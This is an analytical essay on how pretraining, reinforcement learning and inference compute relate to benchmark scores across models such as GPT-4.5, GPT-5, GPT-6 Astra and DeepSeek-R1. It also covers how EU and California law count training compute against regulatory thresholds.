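DeepSeek kept one base model for a year and changed the training that came after it. For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, OpenAI instead scaled up pretraining and left out reasoning training, so the model shows what more pretraining achieved on its own. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), described pretraining and reasoning as separate ways to improve models and presented GPT-4.5 as a step forward in pretraining.

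GPT-4.5 did have ordinary post-training. In the system card, a safety report that accompanied the release, OpenAI (2025) lists fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human preferences, much as for GPT-4o. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, its small reasoning model:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
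| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| GPQA | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| MMMLU (knowledge questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on every test. It scored lower than o3-mini, a much smaller model, by 51 points on the AIME, 23 on SWE-bench Verified and 8 on GPQA.

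OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's pretraining compute. If it was ten times GPT-4o's, the GPQA Diamond trend line predicts a gain of 12 points. OpenAI measured 18, and some of that gain presumably came from the changes to architecture and optimisation that OpenAI says it also made. At 12 points per tenfold increase, closing the remaining 8.3-point gap with o3-mini by pretraining alone would have taken about five times as much compute as GPT-4.5 used (10^(8.3 ÷ 12) ≈ 4.9).

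o3-mini easily beat GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but GPT-4.5 did better on SWE-Lancer, which consists of freelance jobs with the price that a client paid for each. GPT-4.5 completed $186,125 worth of these jobs, and o3-mini completed $89,625 worth. OpenAI did not explain the reversal. o3-mini's reasoning training may have prepared it well for fixing bugs and much less for freelance jobs, as DeepSeek's experiments with invented practice tasks would suggest.

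### Factual recall and model size

GPT-4.5's biggest lead was on SimpleQA, where it scored more than four times as high as o3-mini. To answer without a search engine, a model must have stored the fact in its parameters during pretraining. An obscure fact may appear in only a few documents, and a larger network has more room to store it. Reasoning training on mathematics and code adds few such facts. DeepSeek's MMLU-Pro scores stayed flat over a year of post-training, which also fits this explanation.

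The reasoning model o1 also did better than GPT-4o on factual questions. In OpenAI's tests, o1 scored 47% on SimpleQA, nine points above GPT-4o. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, GPT-4o scored 28%, o1 55% and GPT-4.5 78%. If o1 and GPT-4o share most of their pretraining, o1's later training and longer answers closed about a third of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on SimpleQA and about half on PersonQA. Perhaps a long chain of reasoning lets a model recall related facts and rule out wrong answers.

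OpenAI also reported each model's hallucination rate on SimpleQA, meaning the share of questions it answered incorrectly. The rate was 37.1% for GPT-4.5, 61.8% for GPT-4o, 44% for o1 and 80.3% for o3-mini. GPT-4.5's right and wrong answers add up to 99.6% of the questions, so it declined almost none, while o1 left about 9% unanswered. GPT-4.5 had a lower error rate than GPT-4o because it answered more questions correctly, not because it declined more of them.

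The tenfold compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training therefore can't apply to factual recall. No plausible amount of reasoning training would bring o3-mini from 15% to 62.5% without a search tool. But a small model with a search tool can look the facts up, which weakens the commercial case for a larger one.

### Was GPT-4.5 a disappointment?

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4.5 system card that the model "is not a frontier model" and that it scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. METR, which tests how well AI systems work on their own, found that GPT-4.5 performed between GPT-4o and o1, completing tasks of about 30 minutes half the time.

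Fortune (2025) reported outside guesses that GPT-4.5 has 4 to 5 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. It also reported that many early users found GPT-4.5 worse than o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 at mathematics, coding and logic. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he called this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep offering such an expensive model to developers, and within two months it introduced GPT-4.1 as a cheaper substitute.

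The other reading is that GPT-4.5 improved about as much as its added compute implied, but came out just when reasoning training offered a way to improve with much less compute. The GPQA gain supports this, as do OpenAI's preference tests, in which people chose GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o for 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the query set.

GPT-4.5's compute advantage may also have been smaller than people assumed. Epoch AI notes that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, it used a little over three times as much as a model at the top of that range, which is worth about 6 points on GPQA Diamond. That gain is easy to miss next to the 27-point gap between GPT-4o and o1.

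Pretraining can follow a log-linear trend exactly and still give diminishing returns, because each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, seems to hold both views. According to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he expected reasoning to define 2025 while pretraining hit diminishing returns. But Transformer quotes him as saying that pretraining "isn't dead" and is waiting for reasoning to reach the same log-linear returns.

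A more serious sceptical argument is that larger pretraining runs may keep improving a model's guesses of the next token while adding little useful ability. Scaling laws for pretraining predict how good those guesses will be, and GPT-4.5 may have followed them perfectly. But a model that has already learned from most published books may gain little useful ability from billions more forum comments. Sceptics also ask why OpenAI did not give its largest base model reasoning training if a larger base is so valuable.

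OpenAI wrote at launch that models like GPT-4.5 would be "an even stronger foundation for reasoning", but it has not released a reasoning model that it says it built on GPT-4.5. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the larger base would have added to one. The published scores support the second reading, at least on GPQA and factual recall. As a product, GPT-4.5 was poor value because a small reasoning model did better on the tasks that many paying customers wanted.

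### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI reported 94.6% on AIME 2025 and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, nearly twice GPT-4.5's score on that benchmark. GPT-5 pro, the version that reasons longest, scored 88.4% on GPQA. The following month, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that OpenAI had reached these scores with less training compute than it used for GPT-4.5. Every earlier GPT model had used more training compute than the one before, with roughly a hundredfold increase between whole-number generations.

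Before reasoning models, developers usually used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI says that the methods behind reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a developer that has spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million. As long as tripling post-training is at least as useful, the developer should put its next dollar there.

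Epoch then applies its estimate that reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold for the same performance:

| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older post-training methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

These figures are illustrative. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it spent on either model, and Epoch AI guesses in a footnote that GPT-4.5 actually cost slightly less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million. Epoch also warns that its estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data and that the saving varies by benchmark. The SimpleQA scores suggest that it may be close to zero on a test of factual knowledge.

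This explains why OpenAI could train GPT-5 with less compute, but it could also have run heavy reasoning training on GPT-4.5 itself, or trained a smaller model for longer. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time for either. Post-training at a new scale takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model because the model has to write out all its practice answers. It also requires good practice problems, which take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI may also have wanted lower running costs, though it could have achieved those by training a small model on a large one's answers.

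Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more compute than GPT-5, but gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5. Transformer estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to stay on the old trend. Guesses at GPT-5's size don't help narrow down its compute. *GPT-5*, a page on a private site that tracks AI models, gives a range of 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters, which by the rule of thumb for pretraining means a tenfold range in FLOP.

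The ranking also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It therefore thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5.

### The prediction for GPT-6

Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception to the growth in training compute, because post-training compute was growing too fast for gains to keep requiring so little of it. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips, including those at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch thought GPT-6 would probably need much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, but said it could be wrong if good text or reinforcement learning tasks ran short.

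A limited supply of chips was the other reason for the pause in pretraining. You estimated for Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably more. A run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would have needed 800,000 chips for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments, so You thought using around half its GPUs for one run would have been "pretty irresponsible". He did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

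By some accounts xAI had already completed a 10²⁷ FLOP pretraining run, but Transformer calls that claim dubious and cites other estimates closer to 10²⁶. Epoch's figure of 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4 allows a rough check. At the chip's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, those hours would give at most 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At a more realistic 30 to 40% utilisation, the total is about 3 × 10²⁶, including reinforcement learning. This makes 10²⁷ for pretraining alone look unlikely, though the check depends on Epoch's assumption about part of the chip-hours.

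### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it the company's largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra was a new pretraining run and how large it was. Brockman repeated the GPU count, said much of the compute went into safety and alignment, and declined to discuss the model's internal details.

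OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. This is much better evidence of a new base model than the prices and word lists that outsiders rely on for other closed models. The summary also puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. That is little help in judging the scale of the run, because it is the highest of three brackets on the form and Meta and DeepSeek had both passed 10 trillion by 2024.

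Nvidia, which designs the chips, has confirmed OpenAI's rough number, though it profits from the impression that bigger runs make better models. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive spoke of about 100,000 or more Grace Blackwell GPUs, with 400,000 planned for what comes next.

Outside estimates are much weaker. *GPT-5*'s companion page, *GPT-6*, dates Astra's pretraining from about January to July 2026 without giving evidence. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a training time of 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, without naming who made the estimate. The cost is simply the GPU count multiplied by that duration and an assumed price:

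100,000 GPUs × 90 days × 24 hours × $2.50 = $540 million

100,000 GPUs × 120 days × 24 hours × $3.50 = $1.0 billion

There seems to be no published FLOP estimate for Astra, but the same assumptions give a rough one. A Grace Blackwell GPU performs at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 of them running for 90 to 120 days at 30 to 40% utilisation would perform between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about 30 to 50 times the estimate for GPT-4. The figure would be higher if training really lasted from January to July, and lower if reinforcement learning took up much of the time, because chips work far less efficiently during that stage. The estimate does not separate pretraining compute from reinforcement learning compute.

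Epoch's prediction that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5 therefore looks correct, if "largest" in OpenAI's statement refers to total compute as well as number of chips. You's forecast is harder to judge. The peak speed of 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips equals that of about 250,000 H100s, slightly above his minimum for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. But he was predicting pretraining alone, and some of Astra's compute was not used for pretraining.

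Factors other than chips may determine when OpenAI can start an even larger run. The newsletter Last Week in AI reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned frontier run in August 2026, along with two weeks of reinforcement learning, because of Astra's cybersecurity risk rating.

### Other closed models

OpenAI has said less about GPT-5.5. Its summary for Astra lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic training data, but this does not show how much compute was used to train them. *GPT-5* gives GPT-5.5's codename as "Spud", which is not evidence of its scale either.

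Leading companies seldom publish training compute, so a FLOP figure for Claude Mythos, for Google's Gemini 3 and 4, or for xAI's 2026 Grok models is likely to be an outside estimate. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP shows how uncertain these were even for Anthropic's models of 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Epoch's grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
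| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Anthropic's comments on cost, which allow 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Comparison with the Sonnet models, which allows 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch estimated the first figure from the model's scores. The estimate may be a reasonable guess, but nobody can use it to test whether compute predicts scores, because it already assumes that they are related. The top of the range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is nine times the bottom, a difference that corresponds to more than 11 points on the GPQA Diamond line.

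### If both kinds of training grow together

While reinforcement learning used only a small share of training compute, much of the new models' improvement did not show up in total training compute. Once reinforcement learning is a large share, increasing it noticeably raises the total, and a chart of scores against total training compute may again show a clear trend.

That would be less informative than it looks. Suppose that a benchmark score rises 12 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute and 15 for each tenfold increase in RL compute. If a developer multiplies both by ten with every release, scores rise 27 points each time, and a chart against pretraining compute alone shows a perfect straight line with a slope of 27. A forecaster who trusted that line would expect 27 points from a larger pretraining run, but a developer who scaled only pretraining would get 12. (These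 slopes come from different benchmarks, so the sum is purely an example.)

Adding the two gains may be wrong. According to TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI treats pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute at the time of answering as multiplying each other's effects. Brockman had a reason to say this, since he was arguing for a large increase in OpenAI's computing capacity, but the chess study also found that models with more pretraining gained more from reinforcement learning. If he is right, the 15 points would increase with the size of the base model, and no fixed slope would describe the effect of either kind of compute.

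GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 helped outsiders separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning because OpenAI moved the two in opposite directions. There is no such contrast for Astra. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". It also reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which is too close to the maximum to show much about what each bet contributed. OpenAI could partly answer the question of what pretraining contributed by publishing scores for Astra's base model on harder tests, as DeepSeek published base-model scores for V3.

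## What to count as compute after pretraining

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its largest training run without saying which compute it was counting. Before reasoning models, this hardly mattered because post-training added only about 1% to the total. If reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, including it doubles the total. Including the compute used for experiments or for answering customers' requests can change the total far more.

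### Five counts, from narrow to broad

The narrowest count covers only the final pretraining run. It is the input to scaling laws and seems to be the best guide to a model's factual knowledge. For an open model, anyone can estimate it by the usual rule of thumb. Even this count depends on which training is included, since adding the extra training that prepared V3 for longer texts raises its total by 4%.

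The compute of the whole final training run is pretraining compute plus the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) and other post-training. Epoch AI uses "training compute" in this sense, and most legal thresholds are meant to cover something similar. The total includes updating the model, generating its practice answers and grading them. Grading takes almost no compute when a program does it, but it uses GPU time when a language model does it, as at Mistral. Public data exist for only a few models, mainly R1, Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4.

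A broader count adds the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that other models wrote, and perhaps the compute used to train those models too. This better measures what a developer starting from nothing would need. Nvidia's reinforcement learning on Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but the solutions the model learned from came from R1, which took over 20 times as much compute to train, including its base model. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute for training a larger model that generated its data, and leaves the question open. Including all of R1's training in the total for every model that learned from it would count the same compute repeatedly, but leaving it out makes those models look as if they needed very little compute.

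Experiments come next. They matter for how fast a company can improve its methods, and for how much a follower can save by copying what worked. Companies rarely publish this number, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research and development (R&D) compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models each company released, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

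| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Most of the money went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share might mean that a follower needs fewer experiments, but that share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. Without that model, it is about 12%. Three companies are also too few to show a pattern among followers, and the share for Z.ai, also a follower, is closer to OpenAI's. The table measures spending. Denain and Wu note that experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of dollars.

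The broadest count adds all the inference over a model's life. It helps predict how many chips and how much electricity a company needs, but it is a poor measure of the model's capability, since a weak model with many users can use more compute in total than a strong one with few. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a reported ratio of training to inference compute of about 1 to 4, and expect inference's share to grow. If R1 produced 10 million answers a day at 10,000 tokens each, its inference would match V3's pretraining compute in about 15 months.

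### Why FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars disagree

A GPU-hour of reinforcement learning performs fewer FLOP than one of pretraining, largely because the chips generate answers one token at a time and often wait for the longest ones to finish. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilisation in pretraining. The table sets that beside their two ranges for reinforcement learning, using Nvidia's H800 at its 16-bit peak and a rental price of $2 per hour:

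| Work | Utilisation | FLOP per GPU-hour | Cost of 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 to 35% | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | $160,000 to $370,000 |
| RL, main assumption | 5 to 20% | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 7.1 × 10¹⁷ | $280,000 to $1.1 million |
| RL, appendix assumption | 1 to 10% | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | $560,000 to $5.6 million |

Equal GPU-hours of pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) produce different amounts of FLOP when utilisation differs. At 30% utilisation for pretraining and 10% for RL, RL accounts for only a quarter of the total FLOP. Ord read xAI's chart for Grok 4 as showing equal compute for RL and pretraining, but the split in FLOP could be quite different if the chart's axis measures GPU-hours.

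Converting GPU-hours into FLOP also requires choosing which arithmetic precision's peak speed to use. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia generated Llama-Nemotron's practice answers in 8-bit arithmetic and updated the model in 16-bit, and an H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. For R1's 147,000 GPU-hours at 10% utilisation, the H800's 16-bit peak gives 5.2 × 10²² FLOP and its 8-bit peak gives 8.0 × 10²². Counting tokens avoids this problem, because a token takes the same number of operations at either precision.

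Dollar cost follows GPU-hours more closely than it follows FLOP, but the price of a GPU-hour varies. Denain and Wu allow $1.50 to $3.00. GPU-hours and dollars are better for judging what a developer gave up to train a model, while FLOP are better for comparing runs on different chips if the token count or utilisation is known.

### DeepSeek-R1 under each count

DeepSeek disclosed GPU-hours for each stage of R1's development, which shows how much each broader count adds. The FLOP figures for post-training are based on an assumed utilisation of 5 to 20%.

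| What the count adds | In R1's case | GPU-hours added | FLOP added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | V3-Base, main run | 2,660,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Post-training | R1's own stages | 41,000 | 0.7 to 2.9 × 10²² |
| Synthetic data and teacher | Creating the fine-tuning data; training R1-Zero | 106,000 | 1.9 to 7.5 × 10²² |
| Experiments | Trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, among others | not disclosed | not disclosed |
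| Inference | Answers since release | not disclosed | 7.4 × 10¹⁴ per 10,000-token answer |

Most of the compute behind R1's reasoning went into a different model, R1-Zero, and R1 was first trained on R1-Zero's solutions. R1's own final run took 41,000 GPU-hours of post-training, or 1.5% of what V3's pretraining took. The usual total of 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5%, includes R1-Zero's training.

Experiments, which are missing from the table, could be the largest use of compute after pretraining, or larger than pretraining itself. If DeepSeek's final runs made up the same share of its R&D compute as at the three companies above, the 2.9 million GPU-hours for V3 and R1 would put its total at roughly 13 to 30 million, or $26 million to $60 million at $2 an hour. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek's share could be well outside the range for those companies. But it shows why neither the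 $294,000 for R1's reasoning training nor the $5.3 million for V3's pretraining run is the full cost of developing such a model.

### A larger total does not repair the line

Adding reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute barely changes the score that the old straight line predicts for R1. Counted in GPU-hours, reasoning training added 5.5% to V3's pretraining, for which the line predicts a gain of 0.3 points on GPQA Diamond. Epoch's early estimate of 20%, which was far too high, would predict a gain of one point, but R1 gained 12.4. To explain that gain, DeepSeek would have had to use nearly ten times as much compute on reasoning training as on pretraining, and errors in the compute estimates are nowhere near that large.

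Counting more kinds of compute, such as experiments, makes the fit worse. The prediction depends on the ratio between V3's and R1's total compute, and the two models share most of their experiments. Adding the same 10 million GPU-hours of experiments to both would shrink R1's 5.5% lead in compute to about 1%. The line also gives every FLOP equal weight however it is used, but a FLOP of R1's reinforcement learning raised GPQA Diamond scores far more than another FLOP of pretraining would have.

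### How the European Union counts

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how to count that compute. They are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

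For the 10²⁵ threshold, a developer counts cumulative training compute. This generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating non-public synthetic data. Compute used to generate discarded data also counts, so if a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the developer counts the compute for all 100.

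The annex on counting does not mention reinforcement learning, but its rules cover most of it, because the updates change the model's parameters and the practice answers, right or wrong, are private synthetic data. The European Commission lets developers leave out the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. They may also leave out evaluations, failed experiments, research that only taught the staff something, and the training of a "parent" model whose answers another model learns from.

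For R1, the rules would count V3-Base, R1's own training stages and the compute used to generate its fine-tuning data. That last exclusion makes it unclear whether they would also count R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours, because R1-Zero contributed to R1's abilities but also fits the description of a parent model. The total is far below 10²⁵ either way, but the answer could matter for a developer near the threshold. A company could also train a large teacher, keep it private and release a small student that falls below the threshold.

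The European Commission also treats later development by the same company as part of the same model. All of DeepSeek's releases from V3 to V3.2 would share one running total, starting with the pretraining run. Available estimates put that total at roughly 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after a year of additions, about half the threshold. Over that year, the family's best GPQA Diamond score rose from 59.1% to 85.7%. The Commission can still designate a model as risky regardless of its compute.

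A different rule applies when another company modifies a model. That company takes on a provider's duties if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold. For the riskiest class of models, that limit is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the guidelines, the limit is relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model.

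Reasoning training falls far below this limit. An outside company making R1 from V3-Base would have reached a third of the original compute at about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at least ten times what DeepSeek used. Nvidia's reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 405B took about 0.4% of the original compute. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it mainly forward-looking. The criterion is also only indicative, because the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or risk. R1's reasoning gains could meet that test even though its reasoning training used far less than a third of the original compute.

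For models below the riskiest class, the guidelines use a narrower definition that includes only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". It is unclear whether this covers generating practice answers, which could be a large part of the compute used in reinforcement learning.

Developers may estimate compute from token counts or from chip time. Their estimates should be within 30% of the true value, and developers count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. They can meet that margin because they have logs of every token, but an outsider who knows only the GPU-hours of an RL run can't come close, as the fourfold range for R1 shows. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* lists the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures, the need for standard methods, and the problem of verifying training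 runs that developers do not declare.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mostly to delay rules for high-risk uses. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that the changes neither suspend nor defer the duties for general-purpose models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the 10²⁵ threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

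### California's definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

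California's definition therefore names reinforcement learning explicitly, while the EU covers it under a general rule. A model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and the same amount of reinforcement learning exceeds California's threshold, though neither part would alone. The definition does not mention synthetic data or teacher models. Like the EU's, it also leaves out the compute a finished model uses to answer questions.

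The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written before the bill's final vote, notes that the state's Department of Technology must advise lawmakers on refining the law's scope as the technology changes.

### Capability bought at run time

Both laws assume that a model's training compute roughly determines what it can do. Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that longer answers threaten this approach, because a model below the threshold may become as capable as one above it if its user spends enough on inference.

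On GPQA Diamond, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Ord attributed 15 points of the gain to answers about 30 times as long. That rate suggests that a reasoning model with a tenth of the threshold's compute would need about 15 times as many tokens to close the 12-point gap with a model at the threshold. Users already get increases well above that by choosing a higher effort setting.

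Ord thinks the main limit on using more inference compute is that many methods stop helping at some point, and researchers need time to find ways past these plateaus. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference compute probably couldn't use most of it. But Ord also shows an ARC Prize chart on which scores had not levelled off after a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord considers adding inference to the threshold but thinks this would cause serious problems. One is that a developer can't know before release how much compute users' inference will take. He also raises the possibility of a second, smaller threshold alongside the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for pretraining. To catch models like R1, a threshold for reinforcement learning would have to be below about 10²³ FLOP, which many developers can afford.

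The case for keeping training thresholds rests mainly on convenience. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy, but one that combines a model's size and its data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can do so before training starts, when no one can yet test the model. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues add that outsiders can detect large amounts of compute, and that only a few companies make the chips. They acknowledge as a weakness that reinforcement learning is easier than pretraining to spread over many sites, because it needs fewer exchanges of updates between machines.

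A common compromise is to use the threshold as a first filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds this position emerging in the research on compute rules. It cites Hooker's objection that thresholds ignore what happens at run time and assume a stable link between compute and ability. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get around thresholds, including heavy use of inference. The paper concludes that regulators need rules for inference as well.

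Large and small models can both give longer answers, so longer answers don't necessarily change which models are the most capable. If every developer adds similar reasoning training and every user can buy the same number of tokens, the model with more pretraining should usually still be more capable. A compute threshold would then still pick out the most capable models, even though it would no longer indicate how capable they were. The threshold fails when developers of models below it are much better at post-training than developers of models above it. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 has far less pretraining compute than Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the EU threshold, but scores over 30 points higher on GPQA Diamond.

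## Scores as a joint function of three kinds of compute

No single total of training compute will put models like DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.1 405B on one line. Another approach is to keep pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference apart and estimate what each adds to the score. The simplest formula of this kind is

log-odds of score = a + p log₁₀ P + r log₁₀ R + t log₁₀ T

P is pretraining compute, R is RL compute and T is the inference compute for one question. The slopes p, r and t are the effects on the score of a tenfold increase in P, R and T, respectively. The term a covers everything else, including the quality of the data and the training methods.

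The odds of a score are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 20% has odds of ¼, 50% has odds of 1 and 80% has odds of 4. The base-2 logarithms of these odds are −2, 0 and +2, so each one-unit increase is a doubling of the odds. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the formula can't predict a score of 110%, whereas a straight line fitted to percentages can. On a multiple-choice test, the scale has to start at the score expected from guessing instead of zero.

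### Ord's three slopes

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes four doublings of the odds. As Ord reads OpenAI's charts, this requires about 100 times more inference compute or 10,000 times more RL compute, so t is 2 and r is 1. For pretraining, Ord makes what he calls an educated guess that 100 times more compute, roughly the step from one whole-number GPT generation to the next, is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute, and therefore about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. A 1,000-fold increase in inference compute gives six doublings, so if a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute gives the same six, p is 3.

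| Tenfold increase in | Doublings of the odds | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 3 | 67% | 89% | 98.6% |
| Inference compute | 2 | 50% | 80% | 97.3% |
| RL compute | 1 | 33% | 67% | 94.7% |

### Curves of equal score

With the score held fixed, the formula becomes a set of exchange rates. A model with a tenth of the pretraining compute loses three doublings. It can regain them with about 32 times as much inference compute (10^1.5) or with 1,000 times as much RL compute. By Ord's slopes, these three imaginary models all get the same score:

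| Model | Pretraining (FLOP) | RL (FLOP) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁶ | 10²³ | 1,000 |
| B | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 32,000 |
| C | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 1,000 |

On a plot of score against pretraining compute, pretraining appears useless because A scores the same as B and C despite having ten times as much of it. On a plot of score against tokens, B appears to waste tokens. On a plot with one logarithmic axis for each kind of compute, all the combinations that give the same score lie on a plane, and combinations that give higher scores lie on parallel planes.

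A released model is a line on this plot because its developer has fixed P and R but users can still choose T by changing the effort setting. Scores recorded during a reinforcement learning run trace another line, along the R axis.

The plots people use show only part of this. ARC Prize plots score against cost per task, which is the number of tokens times the price per token. Larger models usually have higher prices, so the horizontal axis mixes T with some of P, and R does not appear. OpenAI has plotted scores against output tokens, with one curve per model. The gap between two curves combines the effects of P, R and a. Ord attributes the gap between o1 and o3 to RL compute, which assumes that P and a stayed the same.

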